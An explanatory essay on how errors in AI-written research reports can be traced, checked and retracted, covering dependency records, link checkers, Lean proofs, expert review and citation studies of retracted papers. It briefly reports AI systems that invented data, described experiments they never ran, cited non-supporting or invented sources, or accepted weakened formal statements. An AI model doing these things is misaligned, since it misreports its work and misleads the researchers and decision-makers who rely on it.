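Suppose an AI writes a report to advise a town on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The report's claims include the eight below. It gives a diesel bus's fuel use as 50 litres per 100 km, but a reader finds that the figure in the operator's log is 40.

| | Claim | What it rests on | After the error is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A diesel bus burns 50 litres per 100 km | The operator's fuel log | False |
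| 2 | Each bus travels 60,000 km a year | The timetable | Stands |
| 3 | Diesel costs €1.50 a litre | A price survey | Stands |
| 4 | Each bus burns 30,000 litres a year | Claims 1 and 2 together | Falls |
| 5 | Diesel costs €45,000 a year for each bus | Claims 3 and 4 together | Falls |
| 6 | Electricity would cost €15,000 a year for each bus | A supplier's quote | Stands |
| 7 | A similar town's energy bill fell after it switched | That town's accounts | Stands |
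| 8 | Switching would lower the town's energy bill | Claims 5 and 6 together, or claim 7 alone | Stands |

Claim 4 depends on both claim 1 and claim 2, because nobody can work out a year's fuel use from the distance alone. If claim 1 is wrong, claim 4 is no longer supported, even though claim 2 is still right. Claim 5 depends on claim 4, so it is no longer supported either. Claim 8 loses one of its two supports, but the other is enough to support it.

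Correcting only the number in claim 1 would leave two wrong figures in the report, while withdrawing every claim that traces back to claim 1 would also remove claim 8, which still has support. A publisher can avoid both mistakes only if the record shows whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one, which a plain list of sources doesn't show.

The publisher can then recompute the invalidated claims. At 40 litres per 100 km, each bus burns 24,000 litres a year, which costs €36,000. Switching saves €21,000 a year for each bus, not €30,000. Since €36,000 is still more than €15,000, claims 5 and 6 support claim 8 again. A council that had relied on the report only to show that switching saves money could carry on as before, but one that had put a saving of €30,000 per bus in its budget would need to revise it.

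Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance, published in 1986, makes such questions quicker to answer. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of starting assumptions sufficient to support it. The label on claim 8 would have two sets: claims 1, 2, 3 and 6, or claim 7 alone. A reader who distrusted the supplier's quote in claim 6 could see at once that claim 7 would still support claim 8.

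The example also shows a limit of marking beliefs simply as in or out. Before the publisher recomputes the figures, claim 8 rests only on another town's experience, and that town may have had different routes or cheaper electricity. The claim still stands, but a careful reader should be less sure of it. A correction notice could say that a claim has lost part of its support even if the claim hasn't changed.

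### Publishing claims one at a time

Doyle's program held its beliefs and reasons in a form that a computer could use, but a normal report is continuous prose that someone first has to split into claims. In *The Anatomy of a Nanopublication* (2010), Paul Groth, Andrew Gibson and Jan Velterop proposed publishing individual scientific statements in machine-readable form. In the current format, a nanopublication contains an assertion (such as a link between a gene and a disease), its provenance (where it came from), and details of who published the nanopublication and when.

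Tobias Kuhn and colleagues later developed identifiers that a program calculates from a nanopublication's contents. If someone changes even one character, the contents no longer match the identifier, so readers can detect the change. To correct a nanopublication, its author publishes a new one that marks the old one as superseded or retracted. Anyone who cited the old one can still read the original text.

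This would have prevented the confusion that the White House caused when it replaced the file of the "MAHA" report. However, nanopublications work best for short, standardised facts such as "gene A is associated with disease B", and less well for judgements such as "the evidence favours solar power, provided that the town can find enough land". The provenance can point to other claims, but a list of sources doesn't show whether the assertion depends on all of them. A publisher would have to add that information for the bus example to work.

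An existing paper's reference list is the nearest thing it has to a record of dependencies, but most references have little to do with whether the findings are right. Authors cite earlier work to give background, credit a method or dispute its claims. In *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework* (2020), Yuanxi Fu and Jodi Schneider call a citation a "keystone" if the argument for the citing paper's main findings would be in danger without the cited work.

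To find keystone citations, Fu and Schneider set out a paper's argument, identify the statements its main findings depend on, and read the passages that cite other work to support those statements. They tried this in two pilot studies. In one, they looked at papers that had cited a study whose results other researchers could not reproduce. In the other, they looked for the statements in an influential paper that most needed checking.

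The distinction could save a lot of work after a retraction. Suppose 100 papers cite a retracted study and ten of them depend on its result. Those ten may need a new analysis, while many of the other 90 need only a changed sentence or a marked reference. Someone still has to read the papers to find the ten, and two pilot studies can't show how often different readers would choose the same ones.

When an AI system cites a paper in a new report, it could also store the passage it used, the claim the passage supports, and whether the claim has any other support. This information is easiest to get while the report is being written. If the paper were later retracted, a program could list the claims to recheck.

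### The cost of recording dependencies

If a person needed five minutes to record what each claim rests on, a report with 200 claims would take nearly 17 hours. Few readers would do that for a document an AI system wrote in one afternoon. If the publisher doesn't do it either, whoever finds an error has to work out what it affects.

This imbalance angered a group of professional mathematicians who campaign to protect mathematics from AI. In October, they complained that nobody in the field had asked OpenAI for the work. In a statement that the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared, they called releasing over 700 documents at once a display of power, 金融界 reports. A dependency record wouldn't answer that complaint, though it would reduce the work of dealing with each error.

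Having the AI system record the dependencies as it writes would save money, but the system may record them wrongly. The systems that Onweller and colleagues tested often cited pages that didn't support their claims, and a system that does this would probably make similar mistakes about which of its claims depend on others. A neat diagram of wrong links could be worse than none, because it would make people more confident in a correction that had missed an affected claim.

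The problem is easier where a program can create the link without a model's judgement. A program that copies a number from a results file into a paper can store the file, the row and the time. This would help with the most common numerical error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, in which an agent reported a real value from the wrong experiment. A proof in Lean has to refer to each lemma it uses, so its dependencies are already explicit.

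Publishers can also limit the record to the claims that matter most. If a report's main conclusions depend on 20 of its 200 claims, those 20 would take less than two hours at five minutes each, and the other 180 could have ordinary citations. For a system like Kosmos, the record should start with interpretations of results, which were Kosmos's least reliable statements and are also the most likely to rest on several other claims.

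### Links that are missing from the record

A program can carry a correction from one claim to another only along links that someone has recorded. If the record contains 90% of the true links, and the gaps are random, the program will trace a chain of three links successfully 73% of the time (0.9³) and a chain of six 53% of the time. Tracing therefore fails most often in long chains of reasoning, where errors are already hard to spot.

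Two supports may also look independent when they are not. In the bus example, claim 8 survived because another town's energy bill had fallen. But suppose that town had never measured its old fuel use, and its accounts relied on the same mistaken figure of 50 litres per 100 km. Both supports for claim 8 would then depend on the error, and the table would not show this. This could easily happen in AI-written reports, because a system that finds the same number on five web pages may not notice that four of them copied it from the fifth.

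The October release had gaps of this kind too. OpenAI revised some manuscripts to state more clearly what they depended on, so the first versions had not been clear enough. Even so, someone took less than a day to trace the faulty construction to the two manuscripts that had borrowed it. One company held all 722 manuscripts in one place, which may have made the tracing easier. It would have been harder if other mathematicians had already used the construction in their own papers.

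Withdrawing whole documents doesn't solve this problem. If OpenAI had withdrawn only the manuscript with the sign error, the two that borrowed from it would have stayed up with broken proofs. A publisher has to record what depends on an error in either case, and correcting single claims only requires that record to be more detailed. When the record is poor, the publisher can mark a whole section as under review, check it, and then clear the claims that hold up.

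Tracing dependencies also can't reveal separate errors with the same cause. A system may make the same mistake in 20 unconnected places, and correcting one leaves 19. Supporters of claim-level correction can answer that finding an error should start a search for similar ones. After a sign error, for example, a lab could recheck every manuscript that uses the same sign convention. It could also check a random sample of unrelated claims and withdraw the report if too many failed.

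That answer is convincing for honest mistakes in a report with decent records. It doesn't work if the system invented data or described experiments it never ran, as happened in many of the papers that Lee and colleagues tested. The same system also produced the record of what supports each claim, so a publisher can't rely on any part of the report. In such cases it is better to withdraw the whole document, at least until someone has repeated the work.

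### Corrections that readers miss

Readers may never notice that one number on page 40 has changed, whereas they can hardly miss the word "RETRACTED" at the front of a title. NISO's recommended practice has no label for such a small correction.

An error in an earlier OpenAI proof shows both the appeal of small corrections and the difficulty of making them visible. OpenAI published ten results together in one document, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The sixth chapter is about games in which a referee questions two players who can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. If the players can win one round at most 90% of the time, and they treat each round separately, they will win 50 rounds in a row at most about 0.5% of the time. If they receive the questions for all 50 rounds at once, they may be able to do better by coordinating their answers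 across rounds. A parallel repetition theorem limits how much this can help them.

In August 2026, a note on arXiv pointed out that a lemma in this proof had a condition reversed, and gave a repair. A strict rule of withdrawing any document with an error would have removed all ten results because of that one condition. The repair was much more useful to mathematicians, who could keep using the result and see exactly what had been wrong.

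But the repair was in a separate document, and someone who opens OpenAI's PDF won't learn about it unless the PDF or its web page links to it. People were also building on the chapter. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (October 2026) cites "Chapter 6: Quantum parallel repetition" and gives the PDF's address. The reference doesn't name a lemma or a version of the file, so a reader can't tell from it whether the paper uses the part that needed repair.

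The same reference list has a better model in its entry for an older work, which specifies that the citations are to Section 8 and Lemma 31 of a manuscript dated 17 September 2010. If that lemma turned out to be wrong, a reader could see that this paper was affected. If the error were in Section 5, the reader would at least know that the paper had not cited that section directly. Authors could cite AI-written reports in the same way with almost no extra work, if the publisher numbers the claims and dates each version.

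Publishers can also link old versions to new ones. On arXiv, withdrawing a paper creates a new version with no link to the full text, but readers can still open the earlier versions from the paper's history, according to the help page *Submission Version Availability*. When authors merge two short papers into a longer one, arXiv's practice is to replace one with the longer paper and withdraw the other, with a note giving the longer paper's identifier. A publisher could attach a similar note to a single claim, giving its old and new wording and the claims that changed with it.

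OpenAI announced its October changes in a change log, a dated public list kept with the manuscripts. This is better than replacing manuscripts silently, because anyone who returns to the repository can see what changed and why. Someone who downloaded a manuscript on 6 October and never came back would still miss the changes, and would have missed a withdrawal too. But a colleague who looked up the paper later would be more likely to notice a missing manuscript than a new condition on one of its lemmas.

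## The case for checking before release

A publisher can fix an error before release by changing one file. After release, it also has to reach everyone who has read, saved or reused that file, and some of them will never see the correction. People who favour checking first therefore want labs to do most of their checking before anyone outside the lab relies on a report.

The Deloitte case supports checking before release. The invented references stayed in the published review until October, though anyone who looked them up before publication would have found the problem. Roberts, too, could have caught the false sentence in his first correction by opening the Berkeley Lab study.

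How much a check helps depends on the kind of error. Software can test links with almost no effort, a computer can verify a mathematical proof, and experts can judge whether a claim is sensible and new.

### Checking citations

The simplest check is to open every link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, an April 2026 paper by Delip Rao and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, measured how often that would help. The team took links from ten models' answers to 100 research questions, and another 168,021 links from three models' answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields. A program tried to open each link and, if the page failed to open, searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The team counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none.

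In the ten-model test, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed to open, depending on the model, and between 3.0% and 13.3% appeared to be invented. The deep research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's deep research tool, 10.1% of links were broken but only 3.5% appeared to be invented, because most of the broken links led to pages that had once existed. In the larger test, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were broken in mathematics, compared with 17.4% in healthcare. These models are now old. The archive also doesn't have every page, so some links that the team counted as invented may have been real.

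The team then wrote a link checker, urlhealth, in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while they answered 435 of the questions. The share of broken links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its answers still failed.

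The checker could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests. When the team tried 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, one or two in every hundred links would be dead but not flagged.

Checking that links work is a large improvement for little work, but it only establishes that a page exists. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links worked, but many of the pages did not support the sentences citing them. Retracted papers also pass the check, since publishers normally leave them online. To find those errors, a person or an AI system has to read the source, which takes more work and can introduce new mistakes.

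### What a Lean certificate guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning. Once someone has written the theorem and its proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", but Lean flags it, and a command lists the axioms a proof relies on. A sign error like the one in OpenAI's October manuscripts would stop a proof from passing, unless the author had made the same mistake in the definitions.

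Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the prose. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with a school theorem: for any two numbers *a* and *b* that are zero or more, √(*ab*) is at most (*a* + *b*)/2. If an AI system writes the condition as "1 or more", Lean will still accept a correct proof, but the theorem no longer covers numbers such as a half and a quarter. The meanings can also differ because of Lean's conventions. Its standard square root function gives 0 for a negative number, so a formal theorem can be true in cases where the ordinary statement has no meaning.

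*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a more serious mismatch. An AI system had written a protocol for two people, Alice and Bob, to agree on a secret key. The protocol computed the key from both people's strings combined, although neither person had access to both. In response, the paper develops a formal language for describing such protocols.

Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines and the definitions they use, and skip the proof.

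But somebody has to read the formal statements to confirm that they match the original problems. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's statements. Mickus and Petkevičius have since checked a few, in an audit of ten projects on Prove2Me, a platform for formalising proofs collaboratively. All ten concerned multiplying whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The platform listed five as proved. Three of these established the full claim, all based on OpenAI's constructions, while the other two covered only particular fixed values. The audit relied on the platform's record that the proofs had passed, and did not rerun them.

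The number of verified theorems can be a poor measure of progress. In one session that Mickus and Petkevičius examined, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none of them completed the proof it was working on.

AI systems can help compare statements, but they sometimes accept weakened statements and reject faithful ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test called LeanTrail, in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never accepted a weakened statement, but it recognised only 52.4% of the properly formalised results. A lab could use a cautious model like GPT-6 Sol to clear some statements and have people check the rest.

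### Did the October errors fall outside the formalised results?

OpenAI reported formal proofs of the main result for 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. OpenAI warned of possible issues in the rest.

The total of 719 excludes the three withdrawn manuscripts, which almost certainly had no complete Lean proofs. If they had, the theorems would have remained proved even after the written arguments failed, and OpenAI could have kept the theorems and repaired the text.

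It is harder to tell whether the original arguments in the 14 revised manuscripts had gone through Lean. A proof repair suggests that the argument had not, but OpenAI also clarified hypotheses and updated a citation, which a manuscript can need even if its main theorem has a formal proof. Readers can compare the change log with the Lean files for each manuscript, since both are in OpenAI's repository.

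The three withdrawals would be weak evidence for Lean in any case. They all came from one sign error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have a 58% chance of being in an unformalised one. The better evidence is that Lean's kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow.

### Expert review

Experts can also judge whether a result is new and whether its authors describe it fairly. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the statement a computer has checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the lab advertises, which can all differ from one another.

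In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site listed a problem as open to mean only that he didn't know of a solution. According to the AI news site The Decoder, GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers took back the claim within days and deleted most of the posts.

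Checking the papers' solutions in Lean could not have caught this error, because they could all be correct. Messaging Bloom before the announcement probably would have caught it.

OpenAI handled its next big Erdős result differently. The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture. Before the announcement, it had sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians to check, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that one of the nine was Bloom, who had publicly corrected OpenAI before.

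The comparison isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI had only a literature search in October but a new proof in May, and its models had improved in between. But the check that OpenAI skipped in October was much easier than the one it arranged in May.

First Proof came between the two, in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians had written its ten problems and kept their own solutions private until the deadline. When OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". By the time Scientific American published *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six.

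Six days later, OpenAI lowered its estimate to at least five and stopped counting its proof of problem 2 as likely correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI had already consulted experts on some of the proofs and used ChatGPT to help verify them. Six proofs are too few to estimate how reliable OpenAI's judgement is, but the mistake shows that a lab's own confidence can't replace outside review.

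OpenAI limited the damage by being open about the uncertainty. A mathematician who read "a high chance of being correct" knew to check a proof before using it, but the October 2025 posts had no such warning.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Sienicki and Sienicki looked at 18 assessments of the ten results, all with Lean proofs, that OpenAI published in August 2026. They found no confirmed error in any main result, but the assessments varied in depth. One reviewer wanted a major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry, because parts of the argument were too compressed to check independently.

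An early audit of the chapter on quantum games wrongly reported that a lemma's condition was reversed. OpenAI's formula had a bar over one symbol, which made it refer to the players losing a round. The software that extracted the PDF's text dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to refer to winning. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. A similar fault in reading PDFs had inflated İlter's first count of untraceable citations. Anyone who changes a report in response to a review should first confirm that the reviewer worked from an accurate copy of the text.

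### Research that has no formal proof

Critics of this approach point out that Lean can't check most research, though within mathematics this limitation is quickly shrinking. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising a 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would take 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI's system took 17. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if it is ten times too high, the system saved more than 13,000 hours.

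Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how recent this change is. In May 2026, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it could do the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. So a lab that releases an unformalised proof today is often choosing not to wait for this check.

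Outside mathematics, the objection still holds. In the bus example, Lean could confirm the arithmetic but could not detect that the fuel figure was wrong. Most claims in policy studies, literature reviews and biology papers depend on measurements or on what a source states, which a proof cannot establish. A formal check of the reasoning would help with some errors, but Kosmos was wrong most often in its interpretations, which rest on judgements that are hard to put into a formal language.

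For this kind of work, a lab has to combine citation checks, reruns of the analysis and expert reading. It can't assume that an automatic check will help much, because built-in checks made no visible difference in Nguyen and Bagci's small comparison.

### Too few reviewers

AI systems can also write reports much faster than people can review them. Signal Desk summarises reporting in which more than three dozen mathematicians described the October release, and many of them found it overwhelming. A specialist may need days or weeks to check a result that the model produced in a few hours of computing.

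The August results received 1.8 assessments each on average. At that rate, the 372 problems in the October release would need about 670 assessments. With nine reviewers for each problem, as OpenAI had for the unit-distance result, they would need 3,348, and relatively few mathematicians are qualified to judge any given problem.

Supporters of checking first reply that publication moves the work of checking from the lab to the readers without adding reviewers. Readers may each repeat the same check without knowing that someone else has done it. If a lab can't find enough reviewers for 722 manuscripts, it can release fewer at a time.

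A lab can also save reviewers' time by giving them only the work that needs a person. For a result with a Lean proof, an expert can concentrate on the statement and whether the result is new. That would have left 419 of the October manuscripts for full review, or fewer if OpenAI had waited and formalised more of them. It also makes sense to review manuscripts that others depend on first. Leech and colleagues note that one October proof, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either of those two could undermine all three.

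### The cost of waiting

Delay holds back true results along with false ones. By 1 August, less than three months after the unit-distance announcement, OpenAI could list five later papers that built on the result or its ideas. One of them, by Bloom and three colleagues, disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. If OpenAI had waited for a journal to review the proof, which can take a year or more in mathematics, work on these papers would probably have started much later. But the outside check was still worth doing, because a flaw in the original proof could have affected all five.

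Publication reaches readers the lab would not have thought to ask. Hawaiian Electric found the outdated solar price in the UHERO report because it knew what it was paying for power. A private review would have caught that error only if UHERO had sent the draft to the utility, which had an interest in the outcome. Roberts's later audit of the whole report took about a week at most, so doing it before release would have caused little delay.

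Delaying a report to check it is harder to justify when the report is urgent. A report on a disease outbreak may be useful for only a few days, and even an accurate warning doesn't help people who have already made their decisions. A lab could release such a report with a clear statement of what it has and hasn't checked. This is a weaker safeguard than completing the check, because readers may ignore the statement or quote the report without it.

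Checking before release can't remove the need for corrections. If each claim in a 200-claim report has a 95% chance of being correct, the report will contain ten errors on average. A check that catches 90% of errors would leave one on average. If errors are independent, the report would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

### Measuring which hour prevents more harm

Labs need to check research before release and correct errors afterward. Which of the two deserves an extra hour depends on how many errors a lab can find in that time and how much of their harm it can still prevent.

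Suppose a reviewer finds one error in every ten hours of checking before release. After release, readers report suspected errors, so staff can confirm and correct one every two hours. If all errors are equally harmful and a correction prevents 15% of the harm, an hour of correction prevents 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 of an error's harm. An hour of checking prevents 0.1, so it is the better use of time. If a correction prevented 30% of the harm, an hour of correction would prevent 0.15, and correction would be the better use of time.

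Errors are not equally harmful, though, and readers are more likely to report an error in a claim they are using. The errors fixed in an hour of corrections may therefore be more important, on average, than those caught in an hour of checking before release. To find out, a lab would have to record how severe each error was as well as how long it took to find.

A randomised trial could supply the missing numbers. A lab could take 200 similar reports and set aside ten hours of staff time for each. Staff would spend those hours checking half the reports, chosen at random, before release. For the other half, they would spend the hours after release answering readers, tracing dependent claims and contacting people who had used the report. A year later, independent checkers who didn't know which group a report belonged to would look for wrong claims, and for documents and decisions that had relied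 on them. They would also need to count the hours outside readers spent, because leaving those out would understate the time correction takes.

The lab should also record how long each report was delayed and whether anyone needed it during that time. Before release, it could plant known errors in some review copies, measure how many the reviewers miss, and then remove the errors. It should break down the results by type of error, because an hour spent running a link checker and an hour spent reading a proof are unlikely to be worth the same.

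## Do retractions change what researchers cite and readers believe?

Whether an hour of correction is worth more than an hour of checking depends on how much of an error's harm a notice can still prevent. The first two views rely on readers acting on a notice, while the third predicts that many will miss it. Researchers have little direct evidence on AI-written reports, but they have studied thousands of retracted journal papers to see whether later authors stop citing them. Psychologists and economists have also tested whether people stop believing a claim after someone corrects it.

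### Why a count of later citations misleads

Post-retraction citations, which cite a paper after a journal has retracted it, are common. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open index of research, listed 397 of them, and 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The 397 papers received 2,210 such citations, an average of 5.6 each, but the median was one, and a single paper received 637.

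Retraction doesn't end citation, but measuring whether it reduces citation requires an estimate of how many citations the papers would otherwise have received. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* did not make that comparison. It counted 6,327 citations after retraction and found that 30% of the articles with any citations had more after retraction than before. The median number of post-retraction citations grew from one after six months to 23 after 66 months, which the paper took as a sign that retraction had not reduced citations. But those are running totals, which can't fall even if new citations almost stop. The before-and-after comparison also depends on when a journal retracts an article, since one retracted after a year has had only that year to collect citations beforehand and may have many years to collect them afterwards.

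A paper's age matters too, because citations usually rise for a few years and then decline. Researchers therefore need to compare retracted papers with similar papers that are still in good standing. Suppose a paper received four citations in the year before its retraction and four in the year after. If similar papers went from four citations to eight, the retraction may have halved the paper's citations in the second year. If they went from four to two, the retracted paper received more citations than expected.

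Some late citations also come from authors who could not have seen the notice. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites research showing that medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a manuscript after submission, so a paper submitted just before a retraction could be published seven months after it. Some studies count citations from the month after the retraction, while Hsiao and Schneider start in the next calendar year, so their totals are not comparable.

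### What happens to citations after a retraction

Mohasel Arjomandi's November 2026 study, which also counted the papers in the Retraction Watch Database, compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journal and year of publication. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. They had 0.66 times as many in the year after the retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years after. If they would otherwise have kept their lead, they received about half as many citations as expected after one year (0.66 / 1.3 = 0.51) and just over a third as many after two (0.47 / 1.3 = 0.36). They still received about two citations each in that second year.

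Retraction may not have caused the whole drop. The controls matched the retracted papers on journal and year but not on earlier citations, and citations to an unusually highly cited paper may have fallen more steeply anyway. Paper mills could also explain part of the drop, because their papers often cite one another. If a mill closed or changed its methods, those citations would fall even if no reader had seen a retraction notice.

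*Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* tracked monthly citations of 218 retracted clinical trial reports for 24 months before and after retraction. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and measures how far the later numbers depart from it. Citations were 22.9% below the projected trend in the month after retraction, and fell by a further 1.9% a month relative to that trend. At those rates, citations after two years would be at 49% of the expected level (0.771 × 0.981²⁴). Matched trial reports that were not retracted showed no significant drop.

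The sudden drop in the first month is odd, because researchers who published that month had mostly finished writing before the notice appeared. Many of them had probably already heard about the problem. The study's breakdown supports this: citations to authors with many retractions, whose cases often make the news, dropped by 48.2% at the time of retraction. Citations to other authors did not drop immediately but declined by 1.8% a month.

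An honest mistake in an AI-written report is more like the second group. A decline of 1.8% a month would leave citations 35% below the expected level after two years, but would prevent only about 20% of the citations expected over the full two years. The study's margin of error runs from about 2% to 33%. The earlier example of checking and correction assumed that a correction might prevent 15% or 30% of an error's harm. The best estimate falls between those figures, so it doesn't show which use of time is better. The estimate also excludes citations from before a paper's retraction, which no notice can prevent.

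One recent study found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint on 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. Andrew Grey and three colleagues had reported concerns about all 172 papers to the journals in 2019. Journals had since retracted 23, issued expressions of concern about 38, attached some other notice to 41 and left 70 without a notice. Citations of papers with and without notices rose for 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way.

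The notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were about to fall anyway, so an effect would have been hard to see. The papers without notices were also by Asemi, so if researchers had lost confidence in all of his work, citations of both groups would have dropped together, and comparing them would not have shown the drop. Also, 23 retractions are too few to detect a decline of 1.8% a month.

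Some of the notices were also easy to miss. In a comment below the article, the team behind the preprint explains that two publishers put many notes on the papers' web pages but did not pass them to the indexes that researchers search. The team thinks its results apply widely, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who also worked on keystone citations and the study with Hsiao, is less sure that one author's papers can represent the rest. The preprint is better evidence about late and inconspicuous notices than about retraction in general.

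### Why so few citations mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider collected sentences that cite retracted papers from the full text of open-access biomedical articles. Of 13,252 sentences published after the calendar year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. This figure is compatible with a large fall in citations, because it covers only the citations that still occurred, although journalists and researchers often quote it as evidence that retractions fail.

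Authors who learn of a retraction often leave the paper out, so a count of citations to retracted papers misses them. Suppose 100 authors would have cited a paper, and 53 of them learn that it was retracted. Of those 53, 50 drop the citation and three keep it and mention the retraction. The 47 who don't learn of the retraction cite the paper without mentioning it. Only three of the 50 remaining citations, or 6%, mention the retraction, although half of the authors dropped the citation because of it.

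The 5.4% suggests that most researchers who still cite a retracted paper either don't know about the retraction or don't think it worth mentioning. Many cite the paper only for background and don't depend on its findings. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* closely examined 24 of the citations in its sample. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Publishers' websites blocked access to many others, so these 24 are examples and can't give a reliable rate.

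Authors seem to mention a retraction more often when people are talking about it. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies of single cases, including Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. From 2005 to 2010, 38% of citations to the paper acknowledged the retraction, and from 2011 to 2018, 72% did. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the share was 47.5%.

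### A model of how retractions spread

LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor's *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2021) uses computer simulations to study how false claims and their retractions spread. Everyone in the model believes a retraction as soon as they hear it, but false beliefs can still last forever because some people never hear the retraction.

Each person in the model is in one of three states: neutral (they haven't heard the claim), false (they believe it) or retracted (they know it is wrong). At the start, one person believes the claim and everyone else is neutral. Another person receives the retraction, either immediately or after a delay. In every round, the program picks one person at random and pairs them with a random neighbour in the network. What happens next depends on their states:

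- If one believes the claim and the other is neutral, the neutral person comes to believe it.
- If one knows about the retraction and the other believes the claim, the believer learns of the retraction.
- If one knows about the retraction and the other is neutral, nothing changes.

The third rule is the model's main assumption. People like to pass on a new finding, but few would mention a retraction to someone who hasn't heard of the finding, because it wouldn't be relevant to them.

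This gives the claim a head start. In a group of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, the chance that two particular people meet in a given round is 2 / (100 × 99), or about 0.02%. If one person knows about the retraction, the chances in a single round are as follows.

| People who believe the claim | Chance that the claim gains a believer | Chance that the retraction reaches a believer |
|---|---|---|
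| 1 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 16.4% | 1.8% |

When the claim has only one believer, it is 98 times as likely to spread as the retraction, but once it has 90 believers, the retraction is 90 times as likely to spread as it was at the start.

If people keep talking about the claim and the retraction forever, the retraction eventually reaches every believer, but this can take a long time. In simulations with 1,000 people, about 90% believed the claim at the peak, compared with 40% in groups of ten, where the retraction could stop the claim from spreading early on.

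The outcome changes if people stop passing on news after a while. LaCroix and colleagues let each person share a piece of news for a fixed number of rounds. When the sharing period was very short, neither the claim nor the retraction spread. When it was long, the retraction caught up. When it was of intermediate length, the claim spread widely but the retraction died out, and many people went on believing the claim permanently.

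A retraction can work better if it starts later. In groups of 100 people who shared news for 200 rounds, fewer people held the false belief at the end when the retraction started later. Early on, few people held the false belief yet, so almost nobody cared about the retraction and the person who had it soon stopped mentioning it. Once the belief was widespread, each believer who heard the retraction passed it on.

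That result is not a reason for publishers to delay a retraction, because delay still increased the number of people who believed the claim at some point and generally how long they believed it. The model counts who is wrong at the end, not the harm the error did before then. A doctor who treats patients according to a false finding for two years has done harm even if the doctor eventually hears about the retraction.

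The benefit of delay also depends on who issues the retraction. When the person who first spread the claim retracted it immediately, the claim often had no time to spread, so few people believed it. A moderate delay made the outcome slightly worse, and only a longer one improved it. In general, retractions worked best when they came from the original source, because they could follow the same paths as the claim. If a lab announces a report in a newsletter, for example, it should announce the correction there too.

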